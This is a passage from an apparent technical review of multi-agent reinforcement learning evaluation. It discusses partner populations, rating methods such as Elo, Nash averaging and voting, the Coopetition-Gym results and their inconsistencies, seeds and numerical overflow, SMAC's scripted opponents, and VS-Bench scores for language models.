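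*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the best entries won by cooperating well. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it was supposed to require, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used these labels to estimate how likely each entry was to have each ability, and a "base chance" representing its performance when an ability is not needed. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries did better than some of them on reciprocity and convention following. The researchers consider it plausible that leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

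The labels are the weakest part of this analysis. Of the 16 labels, three exactly duplicated others, and six more did not go with lower scores, which suggests they did not mark anything difficult. The model uses only the remaining seven. In the printed model, an entry's expected score in a scenario with none of these seven demands is its base chance raised to the seventh power, so an entry with a base chance of 0.9 has an expected score of only 0.48. This does not change how entries rank by base chance, but it makes the numbers hard to interpret. The videos and the bots' returns are more direct evidence that some winning agents were poor partners.

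### Are these the right partners?

A fixed background population lets researchers compare algorithms tested years apart. This is harder in a tournament among the entries, because the partners change whenever someone enters or withdraws. However, the designers' choice of bots for a fixed population affects the results. If a benchmark averages over scenarios, each type of bot counts in proportion to the number of scenarios that include it. In the ten-round game, adding one more tit-for-tat bot is enough to change the winner.

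No mixture of partners is neutral. Even a mixture with equal numbers of each type depends on how the designer divides partners into types. If tit-for-tat and a slightly more forgiving version count as two types, reciprocal partners get twice the weight. A mixture based on the partners an agent will meet after deployment is easier to defend, but developers often don't know who those partners will be. The best alternative is to publish the return with each type of partner and show how far the mixture can shift before the ranking changes. In the example, the rule 16t > 20c + d gives this limit exactly.

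Bots may also be poor substitutes for other partners. Melting Pot's bots have habits that a designer chose, and they do not learn during a test. An agent that finds a way to exploit one of these habits can score well without learning anything that would help it with people. Leibo and colleagues expect stronger algorithms to provide stronger bots over time, which would make the scenarios harder to exploit. But scores from different versions of the benchmark would then not be comparable.

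### Three wins and one loss

Researchers can also test two algorithms by pairing them with each other. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (Ackermann, Osa and colleagues, 2019) does this with MADDPG and a new algorithm, MATD3. MADDPG's critics tend to overestimate returns, so MATD3 gives each agent two critics and trains both towards the lower of their estimates. It also updates the policies only once for every two critic updates, so that the critics have time to become accurate.

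Ackermann and colleagues used the four particle tasks in which a team faces an adversary. They let each algorithm control each side and ran every combination 20 times. MATD3 did better in keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey, and MADDPG did better in covert communication. In the first three tasks, a team can learn a strategy that works against almost anything the adversary does. In covert communication, Alice and Bob can keep Eve from decoding their messages by changing their code often, and MATD3's delayed updates made it slower to change. When the researchers varied the delay, less frequent updates improved results in every task except covert communication.

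The count of three wins to one therefore depends on which tasks were selected, and two more tasks like covert communication could have tied it at three. The two sides also learned against each other, so the results partly measure how quickly each algorithm adapts to a changing opponent. A test of finished policies against unfamiliar opponents could rank the algorithms differently.

### Combining results into one ranking

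Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, are the most common way to turn many matches into one ranking. Each player i has a rating θ_i, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((θ_j − θ_i)/400))

A 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning. Fitting the ratings means choosing the numbers that make the observed results most likely.

A single number per player cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The three get equal ratings, so Elo gives each player a 50% chance in every match, even though every result is certain. Now suppose someone enters a copy of C, which draws with the original. B beats both, so B's rating rises to 183 points above A's. Elo then gives B a 74% chance of beating A, although A wins every time. Anyone can therefore raise an agent's rating by entering more copies of an opponent it beats.

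A more basic problem with using Elo for mixed-motive games is that it needs a winner. If the winner of a match is the player with the higher return, the unconditional defector beats both other policies in the ten-round game. Tit-for-tat never wins a match, because it defects only after its partner has and so can never finish ahead. Adding tit-for-tat partners would not help, since the defector beats each of them 14 to 9. Elo can still compare agents by their scores on the same scenario, with each scenario counting as a match. Leibo and colleagues reported Elo ratings for Melting Pot, separating the competitive substrates from the rest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest for language-model agents, which used Elo to choose five finalists, who then played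 one another.

Nash averaging prevents copies of an agent from changing the ratings. It treats the results as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses an agent and the other chooses an opponent or a task. Each agent's rating is its expected score against the equilibrium of this game. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads weight most evenly. In the cycle with two copies of C, the equilibrium gives a third of the weight to A, a third to B and a sixth to each copy of C. All the agents get the same rating, as they did before the copy was added. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), which compares ways of rating agents across many tasks, calls this property invariance to clones.

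In the ten-round game, however, Nash averaging ignores most of the data. An imaginary player chooses the partner and tries to minimize the agent's score, and every agent gets its lowest return with the defecting partner. The equilibrium therefore uses only that partner, and the ratings are 0 for the cooperator, 9 for tit-for-tat and 10 for the defector. Adding more tit-for-tat partners does not change these ratings. The method removes the tester's influence over the mixture of partners, but only by putting all the weight on the most hostile one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a related objection, that Nash averaging filters out tasks and can be sensitive to which agents are included.

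That paper proposes voting instead. Each task acts as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores, and an election rule combines the rankings. This avoids adding up returns on different scales. Some rules always elect a Condorcet winner, which is an agent that beats every other agent in a one-to-one majority vote. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) points out that Elo can fail to rank such an agent first. It also warns that nobody knows how well voting methods work when results are missing or some agents have been tested much more than others, as is common in practice.

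In the ten-round game, each partner is a voter. The defector beats tit-for-tat by two votes to one, because the cooperating and defecting partners rank it higher and the tit-for-tat partner ranks it lower. Adding a second tit-for-tat partner ties the vote, and adding a third gives tit-for-tat the majority. Voting therefore delays the reversal by one partner but does not prevent it. The rules that protect against copies apply only to copied candidates, and here the copies are voters. Voting also ignores the size of a difference, so the defector's lead of 10 to 9 with a defecting partner counts as much as tit-for-tat's lead of 30 to 14 with a tit-for-tat partner.

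A rating that uses the players' actual returns, without converting the game to a zero-sum one, has to select an equilibrium when there is more than one. Suppose two developers each choose one of the three policies to enter in the ten-round game. Both entering tit-for-tat is one equilibrium, and both entering the defector is another. The cooperator, tit-for-tat and the defector score 30, 30 and 14 when rated against the first equilibrium, but 0, 9 and 10 against the second.

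*Deviation Ratings* (Marris et al., 2025) extends protection against clones to general-sum games. It selects a coarse correlated equilibrium by a fixed rule, so the same payoff table always gives the same ratings, but which behaviour counts as normal still depends on that rule.

### Reference policies as yardsticks

A computed reference policy avoids the need to compare agents with one another. Coopetition-Gym includes seven of them and reports how far a learner's return R is above or below the reference's:

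gap = 100 · (R − R_ref) / |R_ref|

The percentage gap between a learner and a reference depends on how much agents earn regardless of what they do. If the reference earns 10 and the learner earns 12, the gap is 20%. If both also receive 90 for taking part, the gap falls to 2%, although the learner still earns 2 more. Coopetition-Gym's agents keep whatever part of their endowment they do not contribute, so many of its returns include a large amount of such income.

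Pant and Yu compared ISAC, an independent-learning algorithm, with a reference return in the five collective-action environments. They describe this reference as the best return from any policy that contributes the same amount at every step.

| Environment | Gap | Best constant policy | ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamProduction-v0 | +1.29% | 89,390 | 90,548 |
| ApacheProject-v0 | +1.00% | 5,484,826 | 5,539,736 |
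| CoalitionFormation-v0 | +0.81% | 421,152 | 424,560 |
| PublicGoods-v0 | +0.66% | 182,166 | 183,372 |
| LoyaltyTeam-v0 | +0.62% | 123,359 | 124,120 |

A learner can beat a constant policy legitimately. Loyalty in these environments depends on contributions over several past steps, so varying them over time may raise a learner's score. Pant and Yu conclude that ISAC learned such a sequence, and they report that it came out ahead with every random seed. They rule out late exploitation of its partners as the reason, because none of their 504 tests of sudden defection was profitable at the partners' expense. But those tests used scripted actions, not ISAC's learned policy, so they do not show what ISAC did.

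The result is doubtful because the paper's figures for the reference are inconsistent. A summary table lists the reference's average return across the five environments as 1,295,480, but the returns listed above average 1,260,179. ISAC's average in the summary table is 1,272,300, which is 1.8% below the first figure and 1.0% above the second, so whether ISAC beat the reference depends on which figure is used. These averages also mostly reflect one environment, ApacheProject-v0, which accounts for 87% of ISAC's total.

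ISAC's behaviour does not fit the printed payoffs either. Pant and Yu report that it settled at contributions of 35 to 45% of the maximum in these environments. In TeamProduction-v0, the printed formula gives each agent 205 per step if all contribute the maximum and 114 if all contribute 40% of it. A team contributing 40% should therefore receive 44% less than the best constant policy, not 1.29% more. The released code may use a different formula. For example, the logarithmic formula from the basic coopetition game peaks, before any joint bonus, at a contribution of 19, which is 38% of the maximum here.

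A reference can also be too easy to beat. For the environments with fixed relationships, Pant and Yu use an equilibrium computed from the one-step payoffs. Its average return is 19,095, compared with 17,595 for random play and 65,364 for ISAC, although the reference's average covers four environments and the others cover five. ISAC's lead of more than 200% may not reflect better cooperation, because in PartnerHoldUp-v0, one of these environments, the best possible total in a single step is only about 0.25% above the equilibrium. One possible explanation for the lead is the exit rule, which ends the episode after three steps if the strong partner plays the one-step equilibrium. If so, the reference is not an equilibrium of the full game, and beating it shows only that ISAC kept the game going.

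Two reference points are more useful than one. If the lower one is what selfish agents earn and the upper one is the best known joint result, a tester can report the fraction of the distance between them that an agent covers. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change this fraction. On the averages in the summary table for the collective-action environments, ISAC covers 98% of the distance, a tit-for-tat policy 44% and MAPPO 1%. These percentages depend on both reference points being correct, and the lower one here may rest on the mistaken equilibrium of 3.53 per agent. Before using either reference point, a tester should have one agent at a time search for a better reply to the supposed equilibrium and have a whole team search for a better result than the supposed optimum. If either search succeeds, the reference point it tested is wrong.

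## How far does a ranking depend on the reward, the seeds and the software?

To compare reward types, Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms, seven using independent learning and nine using centralised training, in all 20 of their environments. They trained each algorithm under private, partly shared and fully shared rewards, with at least seven random seeds per setting. A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, such as a network's starting values, so runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different policies.

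### The lead changes with the reward

In the app-store environment, the best independent learner earned 8.1% more than the best centralised method under private rewards. Centralised training led by 1.7% under partly shared rewards and by 3.5% under fully shared ones. The leading type of method changed between private and partly shared rewards in 11 of the 20 environments. In nine of those, the lead passed from independent to centralised methods, as it did in the app store.

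The 11 lead changes are weak evidence by themselves, because the lead would change in about 10 of 20 environments if the two classes were equally good everywhere and luck decided each lead. Their common direction is better evidence, because if the directions were random, there would be only about a 5% chance that at least eight of the other ten changes matched the one in the app store.

If the benchmark calculates returns from the training reward, the leader can also change even when behaviour does not. Suppose agent 2's training reward gives agent 1's payoff a weight of 0.8, while agent 1's gives agent 2's payoff a weight of 0.1. The table shows two pairs of policies.

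| | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Total, private reward | Total, partly shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X | 60 | 100 | **160** | 218 |
| Pair Y | 78 | 80 | 158 | **228** |

X leads under the private reward and Y under the partly shared one, because the partly shared total gives more weight to agent 1's payoff. The fully shared reward gives every agent the average payoff, so its total equals the private total. Comparing the private and fully shared rewards therefore avoids the uneven weighting, and the lead in the app store still changes between them.

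The gap shifts steadily across the three settings, from +8.1% to −1.7% to −3.5%. This undercuts Pant and Yu's argument that the size of the rewards cannot explain the change because an effect of size would produce a steady shift. A better argument is that fully shared rewards are as large on average as private ones, so an effect of size alone would produce similar gaps in those two settings.

### One strong algorithm

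Pant and Yu compare the best algorithm of each class under partly shared rewards in each of the four groups of environments. QMIX combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team, COMA compares each action with the other actions the agent could have taken, and MASAC is the centralised counterpart of ISAC.

| Group | Best centralised | Best independent | Independent learner's lead | 95% interval |
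|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed relationships | QMIX, 69,630 | ISAC, 65,551 | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | COMA, 60,792 | ISAC, 65,368 | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | MASAC, 1,138,192 | ISAC, 1,272,467 | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | COMA, 125,819 | ISAC, 122,208 | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each environment and recalculates the gap. They therefore account for variation between seeds but not for the choice of environments. Only the reciprocity interval includes zero.

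The published numbers are not fully consistent. The returns in the first row imply a gap of −5.9%, not −4.8%. Another table in the paper implies gaps of +11.8% for trust and +6.6% for collective action, although the leading class in each group is unchanged. The text sometimes reverses the results. In one passage Pant and Yu put centralised methods ahead under private rewards, and in another they say that centralised training leads in collective action and independent learning leads in reciprocity. Their tables and charts consistently show the opposite, so the text is probably wrong.

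The independent learners owe their leads to ISAC alone. Without it, centralised training would lead in all four groups. A fairer test of centralised training would compare algorithms that share a learning rule and differ only in what information they use during training. The study contains two such pairs, with these average returns:

| Group | ISAC (independent) | MASAC (centralised) | IPPO (independent) | MAPPO (centralised) |
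|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed relationships | **65,364** | 39,733 | 13,489 | **37,480** |
| Trust | **65,496** | 54,771 | not listed | 28,990 |
| Collective action | **1,272,300** | 1,193,689 | 38,490 | **89,460** |
| Reciprocity | **122,285** | 85,620 | 31,450 | **62,120** |

Centralised training appears to hurt SAC and help PPO in every group that allows a comparison. Software could explain part of both differences, because Pant and Yu trained the independent versions (ISAC and IPPO) with an existing library, Stable-Baselines3, and the centralised versions (MASAC and MAPPO) with their own code.

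Another pair of results suggests a fault in LOLA, an algorithm that anticipates its partner's learning. In the trust group, it has exactly the same average (41,160) and spread (22,002) as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In the fixed-relationship group, their averages differ by only 12. LOLA's extra term may have had almost no effect in these environments, in which case its rank there is weak evidence about opponent shaping.

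### What the returns measure

Pant and Yu also estimate how much of each algorithm's return comes from the partner-payoff terms in the partly shared reward. They subtract its return under private rewards from its return under partly shared rewards, then divide the difference by the return under partly shared rewards. The median is 24% in the trust group, 29% in reciprocity, 31% in fixed relationships and 60% in collective action.

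If each return is measured in the training reward, figures like these can appear without any change in behaviour. Suppose four agents each earn a payoff of 100, so their private rewards total 400. Under a partly shared reward that adds each partner's payoff at a weight of 0.5, each agent gets 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 250, for a total of 1,000. The partner terms make up 60% of that total, but the agents behave the same way in both cases.

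With n agents, equal payoffs and equal weights, this share is

(n − 1)·D / (1 + (n − 1)·D)

At D = 1 it equals 1 − 1/n. Pant and Yu report roughly this pattern in the collective-action group as a finding about team size. The formula for unequal agents gives a similar result in the hold-up environment. With both partners at the one-step equilibrium, the share is 39%, within the middle half of that group's values (22% to 45%).

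It therefore matters which rewards the program logged. The standard script in Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* adds up whatever rewards the environment returns, which would be the training rewards. Results from the platform environment suggest that the main study did the same. Some runs there returned about 117,000, but the basic payoff formula allows the five agents a combined total of at most about 69,000 over 100 steps. Adding partner payoffs could explain the difference, but so could a trust bonus that the basic formula leaves out.

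The highest share that Pant and Yu report is 97%, but arithmetic alone would give six agents with full weights only 83%, so some behaviour must have changed too. Five combinations of algorithm and environment had negative shares, which means those agents earned less with partner payoffs included.

Whether the returns include partner payoffs can reverse a conclusion about an algorithm. IPPO, MAPPO and two others had median shares below 20%, which Pant and Yu interpret as insensitivity to shared rewards. If the returns do include partner payoffs, unchanged behaviour would often produce a share larger than 20%, so a low share could mean that the agents earned lower payoffs when they shared rewards. Scoring every trained policy on the agents' own payoffs, whatever reward it learned from, would remove the ambiguity.

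### Two clusters of runs

Pant and Yu trained with seven seeds, then added three more. In the platform environment, the average returns of MADDPG, two of its variants (MATD3 and M3DDPG) and LOLA fell by 59% to 93%. They describe this as the difference between the seven-seed and ten-seed results, but the percentages probably compare the new runs with the old ones, because adding three runs to seven cannot lower a positive average by more than 30% unless some returns are negative.

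The returns seemed to form two clusters, one around 2,500 to 3,400 and the other from 42,000 to 117,000. Pant and Yu checked this with Hartigan's dip test. A distribution with one peak has a cumulative curve that steepens up to the peak and flattens after it. The test finds the curve of this shape that best fits the data's cumulative curve, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between them. The dip is at most 0.25, which requires two tight clusters of equal size. The p-value is the probability of a dip at least as large as the one observed if the distribution has only one peak.

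| Algorithm | Runs | Dip | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 16 | 0.142 | 0.004 | More than one peak |
| MADDPG | 16 | 0.139 | 0.005 | More than one peak |
| M3DDPG | 16 | 0.088 | 0.35 | Not established |

Pant and Yu give no result for LOLA, and they describe M3DDPG's returns as having one peak and high variance. The dip test does not support that description, because it can easily miss a small cluster. If three of 16 runs ended at the same low return and the other 13 at the same high one, the dip would be only 0.094, however far apart the two values were. M3DDPG's runs may split between the same two outcomes as those of related algorithms, but less evenly.

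The test also pooled runs with different rewards, which could separate the returns even if behaviour was the same. But the difference in rewards cannot explain the whole gap, because with five agents and weights of at most 1, adding partners' payoffs can multiply a total by at most five. The lowest return in the upper cluster is about 12 times the highest in the lower one.

A more likely explanation is that some episodes ended early. The platform environment stops if the ecosystem collapses, according to Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference*. Under the basic payoff formula, the platform and four developers together always collect at least 420 per step, so a return of 3,000 corresponds to about seven steps out of 100. Episode lengths would confirm or refute this directly, and we would learn more about the agents from them than from the dip test.

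Seeds may not explain all of the difference between the old and new runs either. In the Apache environment, the added runs used two training lengths. Under private rewards, MADDPG and MATD3 averaged about 210,000 after 600,000 steps and about 643,000 after a million steps. If the platform runs also differed in length, some of the fall reflects unfinished training.

### When the arithmetic overflows

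A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of space, which limits how large the number can be. A calculation that exceeds this limit gives infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", or NaN. Once a NaN enters a neural network's weights, it usually spreads to all later outputs.

In the Apache environment, MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG were each run with 13 seeds under each type of reward. All 39 runs ended in NaN under both partly and fully shared rewards, compared with four of 39 under private rewards. Those four runs all used seeds that Pant and Yu had added later, so with only the original seven seeds, private rewards would have appeared completely safe.

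To find the cause of the failure, Pant and Yu trained the three algorithms under each reward with three critic learning rates and five seeds, 135 runs in total. The highest learning rate was 100 times the lowest. Every run logged a normal return at step 60 and NaN at step 120. They trace the failure to the critic's first update.

That timing is strong evidence against instability caused by the game. Agents destabilise one another by repeatedly adapting to each other's changes, and none of them had learned anything before the first update. A smaller learning rate should slow or stop such instability, but it cannot fix an update that is already infinite. Contributions in this environment are also bounded, so even unstable play would earn finite payoffs.

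Four changes to a failing run help to separate the two causes:

| Change | If the arithmetic overflows immediately | If the game causes the instability |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate | Fails at the same update | Fails later or not at all |
| Keep the other agents' policies fixed | Still fails | Usually stops |
| Store numbers in a format with a wider range | Stops, or fails later | Little change |
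| Divide payoffs by 1,000 and adjust the learning rate to compensate | Stops | Little change |

Pant and Yu tried only the first of these. The third is worth trying because their code for these algorithms uses mixed precision, which does some calculations with 16-bit numbers to save time. The usual 16-bit format cannot hold numbers above 65,504, and ISAC's group earned about 92,000 per step in the Apache environment, so large rewards could overflow it almost immediately. However, MASAC's code also uses mixed precision and its runs in this environment finished normally, which counts against overflow as the explanation.

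The 135 runs did not reproduce the difference between rewards that they were meant to explain. All 45 runs with private rewards failed, although 35 of 39 had succeeded in the main study. Pant and Yu suggest that the main study's longer wait before the first update let some runs avoid failure, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation may be that the reward setting had no effect and all 135 runs used the same reward. For each seed, the first logged return was identical under all three rewards. That would confirm the explanation if the program logged training rewards, as the platform results suggest, but not if it logged payoffs. A single run that records both would show which it logged.

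Ordinary software checks missed these failures. Every run in the main study finished with the status "success", including those that ended in NaN. A separate check of 360 combinations of algorithm and environment found no errors, but it tested only for crashes, and a NaN does not crash the program. Pant and Yu therefore also record the fraction of logged returns that are finite. The configuration needs checking too, because Pant and Yu list the Apache environment with five agents in one place and six in another, while Coopetition-Gym lists 8 to 40.

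Leaving failed runs out of an average can distort a ranking. ISAC's average in the collective-action group falls from about 1,272,000 to 206,000 without Apache. An algorithm that matched ISAC in the other four environments but failed in Apache would therefore have an average about one-sixth of ISAC's. A clearer comparison would use only the environments that both algorithms completed and report the failure separately.

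Rankings also changed between studies with the same package. In earlier results from Coopetition-Gym, based on 760 experiments in ten environments, always contributing half the endowment beat every learning algorithm. FCP, which trains against saved copies of earlier agents, failed badly in those results but was the second-best independent learner in the fixed-relationship group in the 2026 study. The published averages for those ten environments omit constant policies, so they do not show whether always contributing half still beats the learning algorithms.

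### How many seeds, and how much tuning?

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022 and found that weak reporting was common. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. They also reanalysed a well-known comparison in which QMIX beat VDN, another centralised method, across 14 maps of a cooperative combat game. When they used only six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster. Papers also reported very different results for QMIX on the same map, even when the game version and training time matched.

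Practice in 2026 is better but uneven. Pant and Yu report intervals for their main comparison, and Weis and colleagues used ten seeds to study cooperation. But Coopetition-Gym calls for only five training seeds, with 100 test episodes each. The test episodes measure each trained policy precisely but cannot show what another training run would have produced.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two algorithms at the usual 5% threshold, each needs about

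16 × (spread between runs / difference)²

seeds, where the spread is the standard deviation. If returns vary by 10% from run to run, a difference of 10% takes 16 seeds per algorithm and one of 5% takes 64. Seven seeds can reliably detect only differences of about 15%. Pooling several environments helps if the claim is about their average. In the reciprocity group, about 23 seeds per environment instead of ten would be enough to exclude zero if the estimate stayed at −2.9%.

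This formula assumes that a typical run is a good guide to the others, which fails when some runs collapse. The chance of seeing no collapse at all is then more useful:

| Share of runs that collapse | 7 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 21% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 8% | 3% | almost 0 |

Ten seeds are therefore a reasonable first look, and about 30 are needed before calling an algorithm reliable.

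A ranking can also depend on how the results are averaged. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* uses it to check the robustness of the contest's scores. The interquartile mean limits the influence of unusual runs, but those runs may matter most in a mixed-motive environment. If six runs return 80,000 and two collapse to 3,000, the ordinary mean is about 60,800 and the interquartile mean is 80,000. A benchmark that uses the interquartile mean should also report how many runs collapsed.

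Running more seeds cannot correct for poor tuning. Pant and Yu mostly used the settings from each algorithm's original paper and kept them fixed across all environments and rewards. This favours algorithms whose usual settings happen to suit the size of these rewards, since a stable learning rate depends on the payoff scale. IPPO scored below random play in all three groups where the results list both. This may be because its settings were poor, or because it learned to be selfish, which can lower everyone's return. Retraining one agent while the others stay fixed would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that can easily improve its own reward had not learned well.

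In a fair comparison, every algorithm gets the same tuning budget in each environment and under each reward. Twenty combinations of learning rate, reward scale and exploration setting would be a reasonable minimum. The final scores must come from seeds that weren't used for tuning, because the best of 20 equally good settings, each run once, will look almost two standard deviations better than average by luck alone.

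One M3DDPG run in the Apache environment takes about 92 hours, so 20 tuning runs and 30 final runs would take about 4,600 hours for each reward. When compute is limited, testing fewer algorithms this way gives a more trustworthy ranking than running all 16 with seven seeds and no tuning.

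## How do designers choose between cooperative, competitive and mixed tasks?

More seeds and better tuning make a score more reliable, but the choice of task limits what the score can be evidence of. If no agent in a task could gain by defecting, a good result there doesn't show how an algorithm behaves when agents can.

### What each kind of task isolates

The main difficulties for agents in a fully cooperative task are coordination, which means choosing actions that fit together, and credit assignment, which means working out whose action earned the reward. In foraging with a common reward, a robot that stood still gets the same reward as the one that did the work.

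Competitive tasks test robustness against an opponent that looks for weaknesses. Mixed-motive tasks test restraint, reciprocity and bargaining over outcomes that the agents rank differently. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that shared-reward tasks test coordination, and that cooperation is interesting only when an agent can gain by defecting.

A good score on one kind of task is weak evidence about the others. In the Stag Hunt, an agent trained only for a team reward may hunt stag with everyone and earn nothing with a partner that hunts hare. An agent that maximises its guaranteed payoff, as it should in a two-player zero-sum game, hunts hare and earns 2 even when its partner hunts stag and it could have earned 4. Skill in mixed-motive games doesn't carry over either. Tit-for-tat does well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but a player that copies its opponent's last move in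 Rock-Paper-Scissors will lose every round after the first to an opponent who notices.

*Same Method, Different Task* recommends testing agents in both zero-sum and mixed-motive games, using the zero-sum games to help diagnose failures in the mixed-motive ones. If an agent plays zero-sum games well but keeps ending up in mutual defection in mixed-motive games, a general lack of strategic skill is an unlikely cause.

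### Fixed opponents are part of the environment

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, looks competitive. As *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) describes it, each learning agent controls one unit in a battle against an army that the game's scripted AI controls. But suppose the team takes the joint action a in state s, the enemy takes action b, and the enemy's policy π never changes. The probability that the next state is s′ is then

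P(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The enemy's policy in SMAC stays fixed during training, so its behaviour is effectively part of the environment. The learning agents all share the same reward, which makes the learning problem fully cooperative. Agents Lab classifies SMAC as fully cooperative, as do Pant and Yu.

The enemy in SMAC also does very little. In *SMAClite*, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) had agents that acted at random play against the AI on three maps. When they changed the AI's difficulty level, the rewards stayed identical to at least ten decimal places. When they removed the AI player, the enemy units still behaved in the same way. The units' only order was a script in the map file to march towards a point and attack whatever they met.

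In the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), agents can win some battles by memorising a sequence of moves. For the *SMACv2* paper, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that could see only the time step and which agent they controlled. On four maps, these policies won as often as policies with normal observations. The method failed to produce a good policy on only four of the 14 maps. SMACv2 generates new teams and starting positions for every episode, so a memorised sequence no longer works, but the built-in AI still controls the enemy.

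Cooperative agents can also fail when the enemy changes strategy. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim, Byeon and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, on SMAX, a fast imitation of SMAC introduced in *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023). Both algorithms won almost every battle against the default opponent but far fewer when the opponent used a different script. After training with several opponents and starting conditions, they won about 60% of battles under conditions they had seen and about 20% under new ones.

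Newer versions include this kind of variety. According to *MARPO* (2025), SMAC-HARD adds several scripted opponents, random switching between strategies and an interface for self-play. *SLICR* (2026) extends it with enemy teams trained by other algorithms, and keeps some opponents out of training for the final test. These changes make the benchmark a better test of generalisation, but a frozen opponent is still part of the environment, even if it was originally trained. To measure robustness, a tester would have to train a new opponent against the finished team and see how far the team's win rate fell.

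### What happens when designers replace the battles?

Like SMAC, Google Research Football has a learning team play against bots. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025) argues that researchers rely too heavily on these two benchmarks. Their tasks emphasise skills such as surviving attacks and tackling opponents, and are less useful for testing whether agents can search a large area together, act at exactly the right moment, or learn when rewards are rare.

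As alternatives, Papadopoulos and colleagues propose tasks with no opponent, including foraging on large grids, delivering shelves in a warehouse, cooking, and opening a series of doors by standing on pressure plates. They trained 11 algorithms with five seeds each, and the table shows average returns for six. MAA2C is a centralised actor-critic method like MAPPO, QPLEX is related to QMIX, and EMC and MASER add rewards for exploration.

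| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | QPLEX | EMC | MASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 30 × 30 grid, 7 agents | **0.71** | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 agents | 6.9 | **17.1** | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overcooked, one cramped room | **287** | 280 | 0 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked, separate work areas | **488** | 0 | 300 | 0 | not run | 0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 0 | 13 | **200** | 198 | 197 | 104 |

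EMC and MASER had done very well in SMAC, including on versions with rare rewards, but here they mostly failed. The best algorithm also changes from task to task, and MAPPO nearly matches MAA2C in one kitchen but gets almost no reward in another. These results are good evidence that a SMAC ranking does not carry over to other cooperative tasks, but weaker evidence that EMC and MASER are bad algorithms, because Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used settings from the original papers and did little tuning.

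The new tasks do not test a different mixture of motives. Papadopoulos and colleagues reserve the term "fully cooperative" for tasks without opponents, but a team that shares one reward faces the same type of problem with or without a fixed opponent. Some of the new tasks could become mixed-motive with a different reward, as foraging does. Agents Lab notes that agents in the pressure-plate task receive individual rewards by default, but Papadopoulos and colleagues use a shared reward in both that task and foraging.

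### How VS-Bench divides its games

Xu and colleagues built VS-Bench from ten well-known games that cover all three types and make different demands on agents. In the cooperative games, agents have to understand their teammates' intentions and divide up the work. In the competitive games, they have to predict their opponents' behavior and resist exploitation. In the mixed-motive games, they have to balance their own interests against the common good and reach an equilibrium with high payoffs for both players.

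The benchmark tests perception, strategic reasoning and decision-making separately. In the perception test, a model identifies objects and positions in 400 game states per game. In the strategic reasoning test, it predicts another player's next action in 400 more. The decision-making score is the model's return when it plays, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a strong reference policy scores 100. The table gives average decision-making scores by category for three of the 15 models, all from 2025.

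| Category | Games | Other player | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Hanabi, Overcooked, Knights Archers Zombies | A copy of the model | **33.6** | 19.5 | −0.9 |
| Competitive | Breakthrough, Kuhn Poker, Pong, a particle task | A fixed program | **43.2** | 31.9 | 15.0 |
| Mixed-motive | Coin Dilemma, Monster Hunt, Battle of the Colors | A copy of the model | 13.4 | 15.2 | **23.9** |

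OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 31.4, but UI-TARS-1.5, which came fifth overall, did best in the mixed-motive games. A single average would not show this. The 26 people who played the same games averaged 62.7. Newer models would probably score higher, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

Poor prediction of other players does not seem to explain the difference. o3 predicted 59% of moves correctly in the mixed-motive games, compared with 44% in the cooperative ones and 39% in the competitive ones, although the moves in the mixed-motive games came from simple hand-written strategies, which may have made them easier to predict. Xu and colleagues found that o3 collected coins efficiently but selfishly. Coin Dilemma has the same payoffs as Coins, so two copies of a selfish model do badly together.

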